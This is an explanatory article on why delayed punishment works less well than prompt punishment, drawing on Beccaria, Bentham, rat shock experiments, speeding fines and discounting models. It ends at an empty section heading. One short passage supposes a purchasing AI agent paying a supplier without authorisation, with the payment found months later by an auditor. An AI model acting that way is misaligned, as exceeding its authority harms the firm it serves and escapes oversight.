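# Why delayed punishment is less effective than immediate punishment in deterrence and learning

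## Punishment, deterrence and the kinds of delay

Psychologists, criminologists and lawmakers have long supposed that a shock, fine or prison term is less effective at preventing an act the longer it is delayed. This belief has shaped law. Dušek and Traxler (2024) note in *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment* that the hope of reducing crime was part of the motive for the US Speedy Trial Act of 1974. But the evidence comes from very different settings, such as a rat that gets a shock sixteen seconds after it presses a lever and a defendant who waits a year for a trial. Researchers disagree about how far results from rats apply to defendants, and some think that waiting for a penalty can make it worse.

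### What counts as punishment

Psychologists define punishment by its effect. *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment* (Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally, 2018) describes it as the suppression of a behaviour by an undesirable outcome that the behaviour causes. A rat that gets shocks whatever it does may also stop pressing a lever, but it stops out of general fear, which psychologists call fear conditioning. Experimenters can distinguish the two by adding a second lever that never brings a shock. A frightened rat neglects both levers, while a rat that has learned from punishment avoids only the harmful one. A shock too weak to reduce pressing is not a punisher on this definition, even if the rat can feel it. Losing something can also be a punishment, so a fine qualifies if it makes the act rarer.

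Lawyers and philosophers look instead at who imposes the burden, and for what. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart gave the standard list of elements, which Thomsen's *What is punishment?* (2022) quotes and criticizes. On Hart's list, punishment involves unpleasant consequences for an offence against legal rules. It falls on an actual or supposed offender, and other people administer it intentionally, with the authority of the legal system whose rules the offence broke. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001, revised March 2026) adds condemnation. In these terms, a parking ticket is only a "penalty", since the state can use it to discourage bad parking without expressing censure.

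Neither account requires punishment to change anyone's behaviour. A lawyer would still call a prison sentence punishment if it left the prisoner as ready to steal as before, but a psychologist would not. Taken literally, the psychologist's definition makes the question about delay odd, because a shock that came too late to have any effect would not count as punishment. In practice, experimenters keep the current or the fine the same, vary the delay, and compare the results. Deterrence researchers also don't strictly separate punishments from penalties. For example, Dušek and Traxler use "punishment" in their title, but they mostly study a $40 speeding fine.

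### Learning from a penalty and foreseeing one

Deterrence means refraining from an act because of the penalty expected for it. A rat learns about a shock by getting one, but a person can slow down after reading a speed limit sign or hearing that a neighbour was fined, without ever having been fined. As Nagin explains in *Deterrence*, criminologists distinguish general deterrence, the effect of a threatened penalty on everyone, from specific deterrence, the effect of a penalty on the person who has received it. Nagin warns that the term "specific deterrence" overstates the effect. His review of the evidence with colleagues found that prison, compared with non-custodial sentences, either had no effect on later offending or slightly increased it.

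Delay can affect the two kinds of deterrence differently. Someone who receives a penalty has to work out which act led to it, a problem that learning researchers call credit assignment. Someone who foresees a penalty already knows which act would bring it on, and only has to decide how much a penalty next year should count today. A delay that prevents people from connecting a penalty they received to the act that caused it could therefore have almost no effect on how they weigh a penalty they foresee.

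Theorists describe a penalty by its certainty (how likely it is), its severity (how large it is) and its celerity (how soon it follows the act). Celerity has had the least attention. Nagin attributes this partly to the difficulty of measuring it and partly to the lack of a clear theoretical prediction for penalties other than fines. He also notes that certainty depends on a series of probabilities, such as the probability that the police catch the offender and the probability that a court then convicts. Each stage takes time, so celerity and certainty are hard to separate outside a laboratory.

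### Beccaria and Bentham on promptness

The classic argument for prompt punishment comes from *Of Crimes and Punishments* (1764), by the Italian reformer Beccaria. He thought prompt punishment was more just because it spares the accused the torment of uncertainty, and because custody before judgment already takes away a person's liberty and should therefore be short. He also thought it was more useful, because people think by associating ideas. The shorter the interval between crime and punishment, he argued, the stronger and more lasting the association between them, until people see the crime as the cause and the punishment as its unavoidable effect. The tempting thought of what they could gain from a crime then immediately reminds them of the punishment. After a long delay, onlookers see the punishment only as "a terrible sight", and no longer as the consequence of a crime.

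Beccaria had onlookers in mind as much as offenders, so his claim also covers general deterrence. He thought it most true of people who act on their most immediate and familiar associations, and he allowed that someone practised in comparing remote ideas could connect them despite a delay. His point about justice is in tension with his point about usefulness. If waiting torments the accused, a slow punishment hurts more than a quick one of the same size, and a would-be offender who foresaw the wait might fear it more. Some modern researchers have drawn that conclusion, though Beccaria did not.

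The English philosopher Jeremy Bentham treated nearness in time as one of the quantities that make up a penalty's value. His eighth rule for proportioning punishments to offences, in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (printed privately in 1780 and published in 1789), is that punishment must grow in magnitude "in proportion as it falls short in point of proximity". He reasoned that an offender usually enjoys the profit of an offence before he suffers the punishment, so a punishment only as large as the profit will weigh less in his decision.

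Bentham's *The Rationale of Punishment* (1830) contains a worked example for certainty. Suppose an offence brings £10 and the offender has an even chance of escaping. A £10 penalty then weighs on his mind only as much as a certain loss of £5, so the legislator must raise it to £20 to match the profit. Bentham worked out no such example for proximity. He would have needed what economists now call a discount factor, the share of its weight that a penalty keeps after each month or year of waiting.

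He gave two reasons for keeping punishment close to the crime: delay weakens the impression that punishment makes on the mind, and it gives the offender more chances to escape. The second reason is about certainty. If slow cases collapse more often than fast ones, offenders in a slow system have less to fear even if they don't care about timing, and researchers cannot tell which factor mattered from a study in which delay and certainty change together.

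Beccaria and Bentham also point towards different remedies. Bentham's rule, that a heavier penalty can make up for delay, follows if delay only reduces the penalty's weight. If delay has instead broken the mental link between the act and the penalty, it is less clear that a heavier penalty would help, since the offender may not connect it with the act however severe it is.

### Four moments of a speeding ticket

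"Delay" can mean several intervals, even in a minor case such as speeding. In Říčany, a town south-east of Prague, fixed cameras measure every passing car's average speed over several hundred metres. The fine for going 14 to 23 km/h over the limit is 900 Czech crowns, or about $40. Dušek and Traxler obtained the town's records to compare prompt and late tickets, and the dates in them make it possible to follow an offence from beginning to end.

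The act is speeding through the camera zone. Detection is almost immediate, because the system logs the car at both ends of the stretch and calculates its speed, and the local authority receives new offences in daily batches. The driver probably doesn't realise this, since the cameras are visible but don't flash or look like ordinary speed cameras. Notice comes when the ticket is delivered, giving the day, time and place of the offence and the amount of the fine. The penalty comes when the car's owner pays, which is due within 15 days of delivery. Across all the town's tickets from 2014 to 2018, the office took 24 days on average to send one, and delivery took about five more. The average owner therefore learned of the offence about a month later and had to pay by about day 44.

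Four moments make six possible intervals. For the average ticket, detection came very soon after the act, notice came a month after the act, and payment was due two weeks after notice, so "the punishment came a month late" could describe more than one interval. The intervals also differ in what the offender knows. A driver keeps commuting without worry until the ticket comes, but a defendant awaiting trial has known since the arrest that punishment may follow and can dread it throughout the delay. Two delays of the same length may therefore have different effects, depending on whether they fall before or after notice.

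A penalty can also be spread over time. Nagin observes that an arrest alone can bring censure from family and friends and a loss of social and economic standing, and that these informal consequences may far outweigh the formal ones. When they do, much of the punishment comes at arrest, however slow the court is. A prison term takes months or years to serve. A long enough delay can remove a penalty altogether. The authority in Říčany, for example, has only one year from the offence to collect the fine.

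### Which interval researchers vary

Animal experiments usually have only one interval to vary, the time between the act and the penalty. *Sex Differences and Effects of Predictive Cues on Delayed Punishment Discounting* (Liley, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment in which rats chose between a lever that gave one food pellet and a lever that gave three pellets and a mild foot shock. The food came immediately, and the shock came 0, 4, 8, 12 or 16 seconds after the press, with no separate delay for detection or notification.

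In some experiments, human volunteers play a game for money and can lose some of it for misbehaving. *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence* (2020) reports an experiment of this sort that separately varied when people learned whether they would be punished and when the punishment took effect.

Dušek and Traxler measured the delay in speeding tickets from the act to the day the office sent the ticket. They preferred the sending date to the delivery date because drivers who suspect that a registered letter contains a fine may be slow to collect it, so the delay would partly reflect the kind of driver. Court studies often measure delay from a later point. Andersen's study of young offenders in Denmark (2020), for example, examined the time from charges to imprisonment, which leaves out the time it took to discover the crime.

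| Setting | Interval in question | Typical length |
|---|---|---|
| Rats and foot shocks | Act to penalty | Seconds |
| Games within one laboratory sitting | Act to notice, act to penalty, or both | Minutes |
| Speeding tickets in Říčany | Act to sending of the notice | One day to about three months |
| Criminal cases | Charge to judgment or sentence | Months to years |

Even within one row, the delays vary widely. Říčany tickets went out after an average of 51.6 days while the office had a backlog, and after 10.6 days in a later period. US state courts aim to resolve 75% of felony cases within 90 days, but between 2016 and 2018 they resolved only 30% of felony cases that quickly, according to a 2020 National Center for State Courts report cited by the Association for Psychological Science.

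The average backlog delay is about 280,000 times as long as the longest delay in the rat experiment, which was sixteen seconds. Dušek and Traxler report that the criminologists Pratt and Turanovic have questioned the practical relevance of the early psychological studies because of this difference in scale. Liley and colleagues introduce their experiment with the example of a person who spends a whole pay cheque at a bar and faces eviction weeks later. Results from delays of seconds may help explain such cases if the same process is at work in both, but that needs to be shown.

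### Late feedback and late detection

The same four moments apply to AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by taking actions themselves. In late feedback, the agent itself receives the penalty, or news of it, long after acting. For example, a coding agent in training might delete a file it needs, carry on for several hundred more steps, and get a low score only when the finished program fails its tests. The training process then has to adjust the model using only that score, which doesn't show which step was at fault.

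In late detection, those who impose the penalty learn of the act long after it happened. An AI agent that does a firm's purchasing might pay a supplier without authorisation in January, and an auditor might find the payment in September. By then the firm may have replaced the model, making it unclear whom or what a penalty would affect.

Late feedback and late detection can overlap, since nobody notices the coding agent's mistake until the tests run. They differ in who needed to know sooner, the agent that has to learn or the people who have to respond. In the Říčany tickets, only the feedback was late, because the camera caught the car immediately but the driver heard about it a month later.

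Researchers hold three views of how delay affects punishment. The first, which goes back to Beccaria, is that delay breaks the link between the act and the penalty, so the person punished learns less well which act to avoid. The second, which goes back to Bentham, is that the link can survive, but people give a later penalty less weight when deciding whether to act. The third is that delay matters little, or can even deter more, because waiting for punishment is itself unpleasant. Jaynes and Wilson (2022) suggest in *Dreading delayed punishment* that people may prefer to be punished immediately.

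## The view that delay breaks the link between act and punishment

Beccaria claimed that promptness ties a punishment to a crime in people's minds, and psychologists of learning later made a similar claim. John B. Watson, the founder of behaviourism, wrote in 1924 that it was ridiculous to beat a child in the evening for something he had done that morning and expect him to behave better. He accepted a mild rap, as long as the parent caught the child in the act and gave the rap at once. Church (1963), in *The Varied Effects of Punishment on Behavior*, cites Watson as an example of many psychologists' belief that a punishment has to follow an act almost immediately to work.

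This account is about learning from penalties already received. A rat or a child may dislike a delayed penalty as much as an immediate one and still not change, because it has not come to associate the penalty with the punished act.

### Three ways a delay can weaken learning

The simplest reason is that the act is no longer fresh when the penalty comes. The psychologist O. Hobart Mowrer explained in 1947 how this could matter, and Church sets out his reasoning. When a rat presses a lever, it sees the lever and feels its own muscles move. If a shock follows these sensations a few times, they begin to arouse fear by themselves. The rat then becomes afraid when it reaches for the lever, and the relief it feels when it pulls back rewards it for stopping. But this learning can only start if the sensations of pressing are still present, or very recent, when the shock arrives. Half a minute later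 the rat may be sniffing a corner of the cage, with little left of those sensations for the fear to attach to.

A delay also leaves time for other acts, and the penalty may suppress those instead. Moffitt (1982), in *Relevance to Delinquency/Deterrence of the Learning Theory Model of Punishment*, gives the example of a boy who steals a car, has fun with it, drives down a busy street with many police, gets caught, cooperates with the officer and later receives a fine. The fun came right after the theft, and the fine came closer to the driving and the cooperation. If punishment simply suppresses whatever came shortly before it, the boy will be less likely to use busy streets or cooperate with the police the next time he steals a car. So a late penalty could fail to deter theft and also discourage behaviour that the authorities want. Moffitt offers this as a prediction of the theory and cites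 no study that observed it.

The third part of the problem is that the boy had fun as soon as he stole the car, and an immediate reward strengthens the act that produced it. A fine weakened by delay has to compete with the full force of that reward. Moffitt reviews animal experiments in which punishment worked less well when the earlier rewards for the act had been larger, more frequent or more immediate. If the reward continued during punishment, the punishment suppressed the act only partly and temporarily.

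Mowrer and Ullman showed in 1945 that getting a reward slightly sooner can outweigh a delayed punishment. As Church describes the experiment, they trained rats to go to a food cup and eat when a three-second buzzer sounded. They then changed the rule, so that a rat that ate during the buzzer got a two-second shock, while a rat that waited for the buzzer to stop could eat without being shocked. The shock came 3, 6 or 12 seconds after the buzzer began, depending on the group. The later the shock, the less often the rats waited. The rats that ate early took a shock to avoid waiting three seconds for food that would still have been there.

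In most experiments these processes all occur together, because a longer delay gives the memory of the act more time to fade, the animal more time to do other things, and the reward more time to reinforce the act before punishment arrives. However, they call for different remedies. If the memory has faded, a reminder might help. If the learner links the punishment to a later act, it might help to leave the learner little else to do before the punishment. Neither remedy would do much about an immediate reward, which someone would have to remove or withhold.

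### The delay gradient in rats

The main evidence for the account is the delay gradient, the curve showing how a punishment's suppressive effect changes as its delay grows. Camp, Raymond and Church published one of the best-known gradients in *Temporal relationship between response and punishment* (1967). Their rats pressed a lever for food, and a shock followed either immediately or up to 30 seconds later. The immediate shock suppressed pressing most.

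Kamin had found a gradient in 1959 with a different kind of act. According to Church, he taught rats to avoid a shock of 1.1 milliamperes by crossing to the other half of a box within ten seconds of a warning signal. After a rat had done this eleven times in a row, Kamin reversed the rule and shocked it only if it crossed. The shock came 0, 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds after the crossing, depending on the group. The longer the delay, the more times the rats crossed before they stopped.

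A more recent experiment, *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior* (2024), measured how much shock rats would accept for food. The shocks grew stronger until the rat stopped pressing, which was its "break point". With no delay, the rats made about 22 presses before they stopped. A delay of 3 seconds made no significant difference, but the number rose to about 48 at 6 seconds and 51 at 12 seconds. The strongest shock they would take, measured as electric charge, rose from 0.97 millicoulombs with no delay to 8.17 at 12 seconds. The same rats went through the different delays, so something other than the delay could have changed during the experiment. Increasing hunger for the food is an unlikely explanation, because the rats' rate of pressing without shocks was about 122 presses per session at both the beginning and the end. But they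 could have been getting used to the shocks.

The experimental results are much more consistent about the direction of the gradient than about its shape. Moffitt cites Church's 1969 review of animal studies in which the effectiveness of punishment fell rapidly over the first five seconds. The rats in the 2024 study showed no clear change over the first three seconds, a large change by six, and almost none after that. Some of this disagreement is to be expected. Solomon (1964) pointed out that changing only the intensity of the shock could produce very different outcomes, and that albino rats resisted punishment more than hooded rats did. Church also notes that Bevan and Dukes didn't find a delay gradient in a Y-shaped maze in 1955, although Warden and Diamond had found one in the same type of maze in 1931.

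### How far a stronger shock makes up for delay

Cohen (1968), in *Punishment*, varied the delay and strength of shocks together to examine how they interacted to make a rewarded response rarer and slower. On each trial, rats could respond for a reward, and a shock came 0, 7, 14 or 28 seconds after the response. In the 2024 break-point experiment, shocks delayed by 12 seconds still stopped the rats eventually, but they had to be much stronger than immediate ones.

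The strength of the shock may also help explain why some experiments find a steep gradient and others find a shallow one or none. According to Church, a very weak shock has no effect on the act, a somewhat stronger one suppresses it for a while, a stronger one still suppresses it partly but lastingly, and a very strong one stops it for good. In a 1962 experiment by Karsh, for example, rats ran down an alley to a place where they got both food and a shock. At 75 volts they ran about as fast as rats that got no shock, and at 150 volts they slowed down but kept running. At 300 and 600 volts they stopped within a few trials. Only shocks of intermediate strength can reveal a gradient, because a very strong shock might stop the rats completely at every delay, making delay seem unimportant, and a very weak one might not suppress the act even without a delay.

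The trade-off also bears on the difference between Beccaria's reasoning and Bentham's. If a 12-second delay had completely cut the connection between act and shock, a stronger shock should not have helped, because the rat would have had no more reason to connect it with the lever press. A delay of this length therefore seems to have weakened the link without breaking it, so a stronger shock could still have an effect. This supports Bentham's rule that a heavier penalty can compensate for a later one, but does not confirm it, because a stronger shock may also frighten the animal in general, and a frightened rat responds less whatever it has learned about the response.

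### Suppression by fear alone

William Estes raised this difficulty in 1944, in an influential study of punishment. Church describes two of his experiments. In one, rats got a severe shock each time they pressed a lever during a ten-minute session. In the other, they got shocks about every 30 seconds, but never during a press or immediately after one. Both groups pressed less, by a similar amount. If shocks unrelated to the act can suppress it as much as shocks that follow it, it's hard to see why it should matter how soon the shock follows the act.

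Later experimenters found that it mattered whether the act caused the shock. Hunt and Brady gave some rats a shock for every press they made during a three-minute signal, and gave others two shocks at the end of the signal whatever they did. Both groups almost stopped pressing during the signal. But the rats that got shocks regardless of what they did crouched, froze and defecated, and they also pressed less when the signal was absent. The rats that got shocks for pressing kept starting to press and then stopping, which looks much more like knowing what not to do. Azrin found that pigeons pecked far less when the shock depended on a peck than when it came regardless. Church concludes that both sides were right, because shocks suppress behaviour by frightening animals and suppress it more when they depend on the act.

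He also admits that none of the experimenters had made sure that both groups got the same number of shocks at the same times. The obvious remedy is to pair the rats and shock both whenever one of them, the "experimental" rat, presses the lever, but this introduces a bias. Suppose that timing makes no difference and that some rats are simply more sensitive to shock than others. If the experimental rat is the more sensitive one, it soon stops pressing, which ends the shocks for both, and its partner carries on pressing. If the partner is the more sensitive one, it stops early, and the experimental rat keeps pressing until it has had enough shocks to stop too. Across many pairs, the partners would press more than the experimental rats, and the experimenter would wrongly attribute the difference to timing.

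A late punishment may reduce an act through general fear, so the reduction doesn't prove that the animal has connected the punishment with the act. Kamin's rats crossed more often when the shock came after a 40-second delay than when it came immediately, but rats that got no shocks crossed considerably more often still. Kamin attributed the remaining suppression at 40 seconds to the general emotional effect of shock.

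The effects of fear and learning may also be hard to tell apart at first. Moffitt quotes a 1966 review by Azrin, who concluded that delayed shocks suppressed responding as well as immediate ones for the first hour. Later, animals given delayed shocks went back to responding, often completely, while immediate shocks kept suppressing it. One explanation is that any shocks frighten an animal into stopping at first, but only shocks it can connect to its own act keep restraining it after the fear fades. A short experiment could therefore miss the difference between immediate and delayed punishment.

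The best-known exception to the gradient can be explained in the same way. Rats that receive food at regular intervals drink large amounts of water in between, a behavior called schedule-induced drinking. In *Effects of electric-shock delivery on schedule-induced water intake* (*Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior*, 1976), Hymowitz gave rats food every 40 seconds and shocks at irregular times, on average once a minute. The apparatus held back any shock that would have come too soon after a lick, with the minimum delay set between 1 and 15 seconds. Over a wide range of intensities, shocks of similar strength reduced drinking by similar amounts at every delay.

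But licking didn't cause these shocks. They came whether the rat drank or not, and a lick could only postpone one. Since there was no link between act and penalty, a delay couldn't weaken it, and the rats probably drank less because they were afraid. Hymowitz did find that shocks reduced drinking less in hungrier rats, kept at 70% of their normal weight, than in rats kept at 90%. The experiment is evidence against the idea that the time between any act and any shock matters in itself, but much weaker evidence against the learning account, which is about acts that cause the penalty. The lack of a gradient in Bevan and Dukes's maze is stronger evidence against that account.

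Rats that seem unaffected by punishment provide more direct evidence that the link matters. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection* (2019), both of two levers produced food. One also produced a signal that ended in a half-second shock, and the other produced a harmless signal. The researchers concluded that the insensitive rats kept pressing the harmful lever because they failed to detect which lever brought the shock. They rejected the explanations that these rats didn't mind the shock much or wanted the food too badly to stop. The result shows that a punishment can be as unpleasant as intended and still fail because the learner hasn't identified its cause. The study didn't compare delays, so it doesn't show that delay causes such failures.

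### Adults and children in the laboratory

Fewer experimenters have tested delayed punishment on people. In *Effect of delayed punishment on an immediately rewarded response in humans*, Banks and Vogel-Sprott (1965) reproduced the car thief's conflict by giving people an immediate reward and a later electric shock. Trenholme and Baron (1975) used loud noise as the penalty. In both studies, punishment suppressed the response less when it was delayed. The delays had to fit within a laboratory session, so they were closer to those in the rat experiments than to those in court.

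Most of the studies of children made a slightly different comparison, between punishing a forbidden act as it begins and punishing it afterwards. Richard Walters, Ross Parke, Justin Aronfreed and their colleagues ran several experiments of this kind in the 1960s. Typically an adult showed a child some toys and punished the child for choosing an attractive one. Some children heard a sharp "no" as they reached for the toy, and others heard it only after they had held the toy for a few seconds. Parke also used a loud buzzer as the penalty. When the adult then left the children alone with the toys, those who had been punished early were better at resisting the forbidden one. Moffitt, citing a 1965 experiment by Aronfreed and Reber among others, concludes that punishing as early as possible in a sequence of acts is much more effective than punishing after the sequence is complete.

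Mowrer's theory explains this well. A child who hears "no" while reaching for a toy comes to feel uneasy when reaching, which is early enough to stop. If the child hears it only while holding the toy, the unease comes with holding it, after the child has already had some of the reward. But in these experiments, the children in the late group had also completed the act and enjoyed the toy, so their worse behaviour afterwards could have come from the reward rather than the few extra seconds of delay.

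Moffitt quotes Aronfreed's own warning that most such experiments asked children to tell a "correct" toy from a "forbidden" one, and that there had been little work on using punishment to suppress something a child was strongly motivated to do. Stealing a car for fun is more like the second case. Moffitt also notes that most of the human subjects in punishment research had been very young children, college students, psychiatric inpatients or people with intellectual disabilities. Few were ordinary adolescents or young offenders.

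Clinical evidence is harder still to interpret. Church describes a five-year-old boy who stole, set fires and ran away from school, and whose parents, on a therapist's instructions, punished him severely and immediately each time. The main problems disappeared within a week and hadn't returned eleven months later. Nobody tried the same punishments with a delay, and other psychologists doubted that the change would last or worried about side effects. One punishment was cancelling the boy's birthday party. The parents could announce that at once, but he presumably felt the loss on his birthday, so this punishment was partly delayed.

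Delay matters in treating behaviour disorders because carers and therapists often can't respond at once. Lerman and Vorndran (2002), in *On the status of knowledge for using punishment*, reviewed laboratory and clinical findings and called for a better understanding of how punishment works. Meindl and Casey (2012), in *Increasing the suppressive effect of delayed punishers*, say only that delay may reduce suppression, and devote much of their review to ways to compensate, including methods that could connect the penalty to the earlier act.

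### From seconds to months

The delays that Moffitt and Church report from gradient experiments are seconds long, so these experiments don't show that a twelve-month court case works like a very long version of a twelve-second delay. Moffitt comes close to treating the two as alike when she writes that a multitude of animal studies have proven Watson right. Watson was talking about a beating in the evening for something done in the morning, and a gap of several hours is far outside the range of those experiments.

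If a delay has most of its effect within the first minute, the curve is nearly flat by ten days, and the rat experiments would give no reason to expect a fine to work better after ten days than after fifty. Someone who argues that shortening a court case from twelve months to six would make punishment more effective would need evidence of another process that operates over months, such as ordinary forgetting.

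The length of the gradient also varies. Rats that fall ill an hour or more after tasting a new food will often avoid it from then on, even if this happened only once. Moffitt mentions eating and drinking as the exception to a general rule that a single punishment doesn't suppress an animal's behaviour. A rat can easily link an illness to an unfamiliar taste, since it usually hasn't eaten many other new things in the meantime. A lever press is a much less obvious cause of a shock to the feet. The delay a learner can tolerate seems to depend on how easily it can identify the cause, which gives people a large advantage.

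The legal scholar Johannes Andenaes made this point about the criminal law. An offender normally knows beforehand that the law forbids the act and threatens a penalty, and so understands the penalty as a response to breaking that rule. Moffitt quotes him contrasting the offender with a confused rat or pigeon trying to adapt to a psychologist's incomprehensible manipulations. The speeding tickets in Říčany identify the offence, so recipients know what the fine is for even though it arrives after the drive. A judge or police officer can also describe the act when imposing the penalty, and Aronfreed thought that such explanations could connect a delayed punishment to the act.

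The criminologists Franklin Zimring and Gordon Hawkins objected to the comparison on other grounds. Laboratory punishment works by penalizing the same act many times in a short period, whereas a court usually penalizes an offence once, and any second penalty may come long afterwards. They also complained that nearly all of the research used electric shock. Barry Singer replied that slaps, buzzers, confinement in a box and removal from a source of reward gave the same results. Moffitt accepts that reply but thinks the other objections remain unanswered. She adds that courts want a boy punished for drinking to stop stealing as well, but she found no studies, with animals or people, of whether the effect of punishing one act extends to such a wide class of acts.

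For an offender caught in the act, being caught is the first unpleasant consequence. Zimring and Hawkins observed that it is the only part of the legal process that could come soon enough to resemble an immediate punishment in a laboratory. The evidence on whether it deters reoffending is mixed. Gold and Williams concluded from a national study in 1969 that apprehension encouraged further delinquency, while Rydelius reported in 1980 that boys who had felt afraid when caught were less likely to reoffend. Those boys may have differed from the others in other ways, so fear may not be what kept them out of trouble. Moffitt found no studies comparing young people caught in the act with those caught later. She warned that such a comparison would have to allow for differences in intelligence, social class and physical clumsiness, since these affect who gets caught quickly.

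Some of the mechanisms behind the gradient apply less well to delays of months. Fading sensations matter little to someone who can read in a summons what he is being punished for. Punishing the wrong act also looks less likely, because the boy in Moffitt's example knows that the fine is for the car. He may well avoid busy streets next time, but that could be because he has correctly worked out how the police caught him, and a faster fine wouldn't change that.

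The advantage of the immediate reward, by contrast, can grow as the delay gets longer. In Říčany the average car owner learned of an offence about a month after it happened. A commuter who sped past the cameras every working day would have saved a little time on about twenty trips before the first ticket came. He would know what the ticket was for, but by then speeding on that road might already be a habit.

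## The view that delay lowers the expected cost

Economists have developed Bentham's view of delay into an account that does not depend on a failure of learning. A would-be offender may know the exact penalty and its likelihood and still discount it, which means giving it less weight because it lies in the future.

In the economist Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, an offender compares the benefit of a crime with its expected cost, which depends on the certainty and severity of punishment. According to *Criminal Discount Factors and Deterrence* (Mastrobuoni and Rivers, 2016), economists have recognized since at least 1973 that discounting also affects this comparison.

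### The condition for deterrence

Suppose that an offender receives a gain G at once and keeps it even if the police catch him. With probability p, he will also have to pay a penalty F after a delay t. The discount weight D(t) is the share of its weight that the penalty keeps over that delay. It is 1 for an immediate penalty and smaller for a later one. The threat deters him if

G < p × F × D(t)

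The formula simplifies by treating a one-in-four chance of losing 1,000 as equivalent to a certain loss of 250, though many people would prefer one to the other.

Suppose an offence brings a gain of 200 and a 0.25 probability of a 1,000 penalty. If the penalty is immediate, the expected penalty is 250, which is enough to deter. A delayed penalty stops being enough once its discount weight falls below 0.8, because 0.8 times 250 is 200. How long a delay that takes depends on how the offender discounts future penalties, which economists model with several formulas.

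In exponential discounting, a penalty loses the same fraction of its weight with each period of delay. With a discount factor of 0.95 a year, its weight after five years is 0.95^5, or about 0.77. The expected penalty is then worth about 193 to the offender, so he commits the crime. The threat stops deterring him once the delay exceeds about four years and four months.

Someone with present bias gives less weight to everything that isn't immediate. If he gives a delayed penalty 0.7 of its full weight, the expected penalty falls to 175 whether it comes tomorrow or in five years, so any delay makes deterrence fail. Economists usually combine present bias with exponential discounting, so that the weight drops immediately and then declines slowly as the delay grows.

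Hyperbolic discounting is steep at first and then flattens out. The weight is 1/(1 + kt), where t is the delay and k sets how fast the weight falls. If k is 0.1 a month, the expected penalty falls to 200 after two and a half months and to about 114 after a year. The first month of delay lowers it by 23, and the thirteenth by only 5.

A legislator can restore deterrence by raising the penalty above G/(p × D(t)). This threshold is 800 for an immediate penalty and 800 divided by the discount weight, D(t), for a later one.

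| How the offender discounts | Value after 1 month | After 3 months | After 1 year | After 5 years | Penalty needed at 1 year | Penalty needed at 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, 0.95 a year | 249 | 247 | 238 | 193 | 842 | 1,034 |
| Present bias only, 0.7 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 1,143 | 1,143 |
| Hyperbolic, 0.1 a month | 227 | 192 | 114 | 36 | 1,760 | 5,600 |

This quantifies Bentham's rule that a penalty must increase the longer it is delayed. A 3.4% increase offsets five years of delay for the patient offender, but deterring the hyperbolic discounter would take a penalty more than five times as large, which he might be unable to pay. The legislator could instead raise the probability of punishment. With a five-year delay, raising it from 0.25 to 0.26 would deter the patient offender, but even certain punishment would not deter the hyperbolic discounter, because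 he would discount the penalty of 1,000 to only 143.

### From now to soon, and from soon to later

A court that cuts its delays from three months to one may deter little additional crime if offenders have present bias. With the weight of 0.7 and a discount factor of 0.95 a year, the expected penalty is worth 250 now, 174 after one month and 173 after three. Even a short delay causes almost all of the loss, so only an immediate penalty would recover it. The hyperbolic discounter would respond to the faster court, since the expected penalty would rise from 192 to 227 and again exceed the gain from the crime. Whether faster courts deter crime therefore depends on the shape of people's discounting as well as on how impatient they are overall.

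Delays of this length hardly matter to a patient offender. Someone with a discount factor of 0.95 a year would discount a $40 fine by about 50 cents for a three-month wait, so on this account it's no surprise that Dušek and Traxler detected no clear effect of late tickets on later speeding. The hyperbolic discounter would discount the fine by about $9, which might have been enough to produce a noticeable effect.

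Present bias can also make people break their own resolutions. If the offender thinks about the crime a month beforehand, the gain and the penalty are both in the future, so each loses 30% of its weight. He compares a gain of 140 with an expected penalty of 175 and decides against it. When the opportunity arrives, the gain is immediate and counts in full, so he compares 200 with 175 and goes ahead, even though he has learned nothing new about the penalty.

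### Why longer prison terms add little

Doubling a fine doubles its expected cost, just as doubling the probability of punishment does. Doubling a prison term raises the expected cost by less, because the extra years come at the end of the sentence, where an offender who discounts the future gives them the least weight. Suppose every year in prison is equally unpleasant and he discounts exponentially by a factor δ a year. A term of T years then weighs (1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) times as much as its first year, and doubling the term increases its weight by a fraction δ^T.

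With an annual discount factor of 0.95, doubling a five-year term makes it seem 77% worse to the offender, and doubling a ten-year term makes it seem 60% worse. With a factor of 0.74, the same changes make the terms seem only 22% and 5% worse, and even a life sentence seems less than four times as bad as one year.

Mastrobuoni and Rivers estimated the factor of 0.74 from a mass pardon in Italy. In the summer of 2006, the Italian parliament tried to relieve overcrowding by freeing inmates who had less than three years left to serve. More than 20,000 people left prison, over a third of all inmates. If a court convicted them again, they generally had to serve the pardoned time on top of the new sentence. Two people with the same original sentence could therefore face different additions for the same new crime because one had entered prison earlier than the other. About 22% of those freed were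 back in prison within 17 months.

The added time would begin only after the new sentence ended, so the longer the new sentence a person could expect, the further away the added time was. Mastrobuoni and Rivers used the length of a person's original sentence as a guide to the length of the next one. Among people whose original sentence was under a year, each extra month of pardoned time lowered the share who returned to prison by 1.46 percentage points. The effect was 0.50 points for original sentences of one to two years and close to zero for those of more than six years. The researchers fitted an exponential model to this pattern and got a yearly factor of 0.74 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 0.83).

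The pattern has other possible explanations. Drago, Galbiati and Vertova, who had studied the same pardon earlier, suggested that prison doesn't deter more dangerous people, who also get the longest sentences. Allowing for the type of crime lowered the estimate only slightly, to 0.70, which is some evidence against this explanation. Prisoners might also get used to prison, which would make the later years less unpleasant. Mastrobuoni and Rivers reply that for this to explain the pattern, the fifteenth year would have to be only about 1% as bad as the first. They also cite studies that found no correlation between time served and depression or anxiety.

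The pardon provides much less evidence about how people weigh the present against the near future. None of the former inmates faced a sentence of only a few weeks, and if present bias reduced the weight of all prison time equally, it would be indistinguishable from a milder dislike of prison. The hyperbolic formula fitted the data worse than the exponential one, but the hyperbolic estimate was so imprecise that it was consistent with no discounting.

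Discounting could explain why some very large sentence increases have had modest effects. California's three-strikes law lengthened sentences for certain repeat offenders by about 313%, compared with 37% for the Italian pardon, yet reoffending fell by about 17% in both cases. When Mastrobuoni and Rivers discounted the later years, they calculated that the threatened time in prison became only 24% worse in California and 18% worse in Italy. Discounting may also partly explain why researchers find stronger effects for certainty than for severity, since a higher chance of prison makes the first year, which offenders weigh most heavily, more likely.

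### Florida teenagers at eighteen

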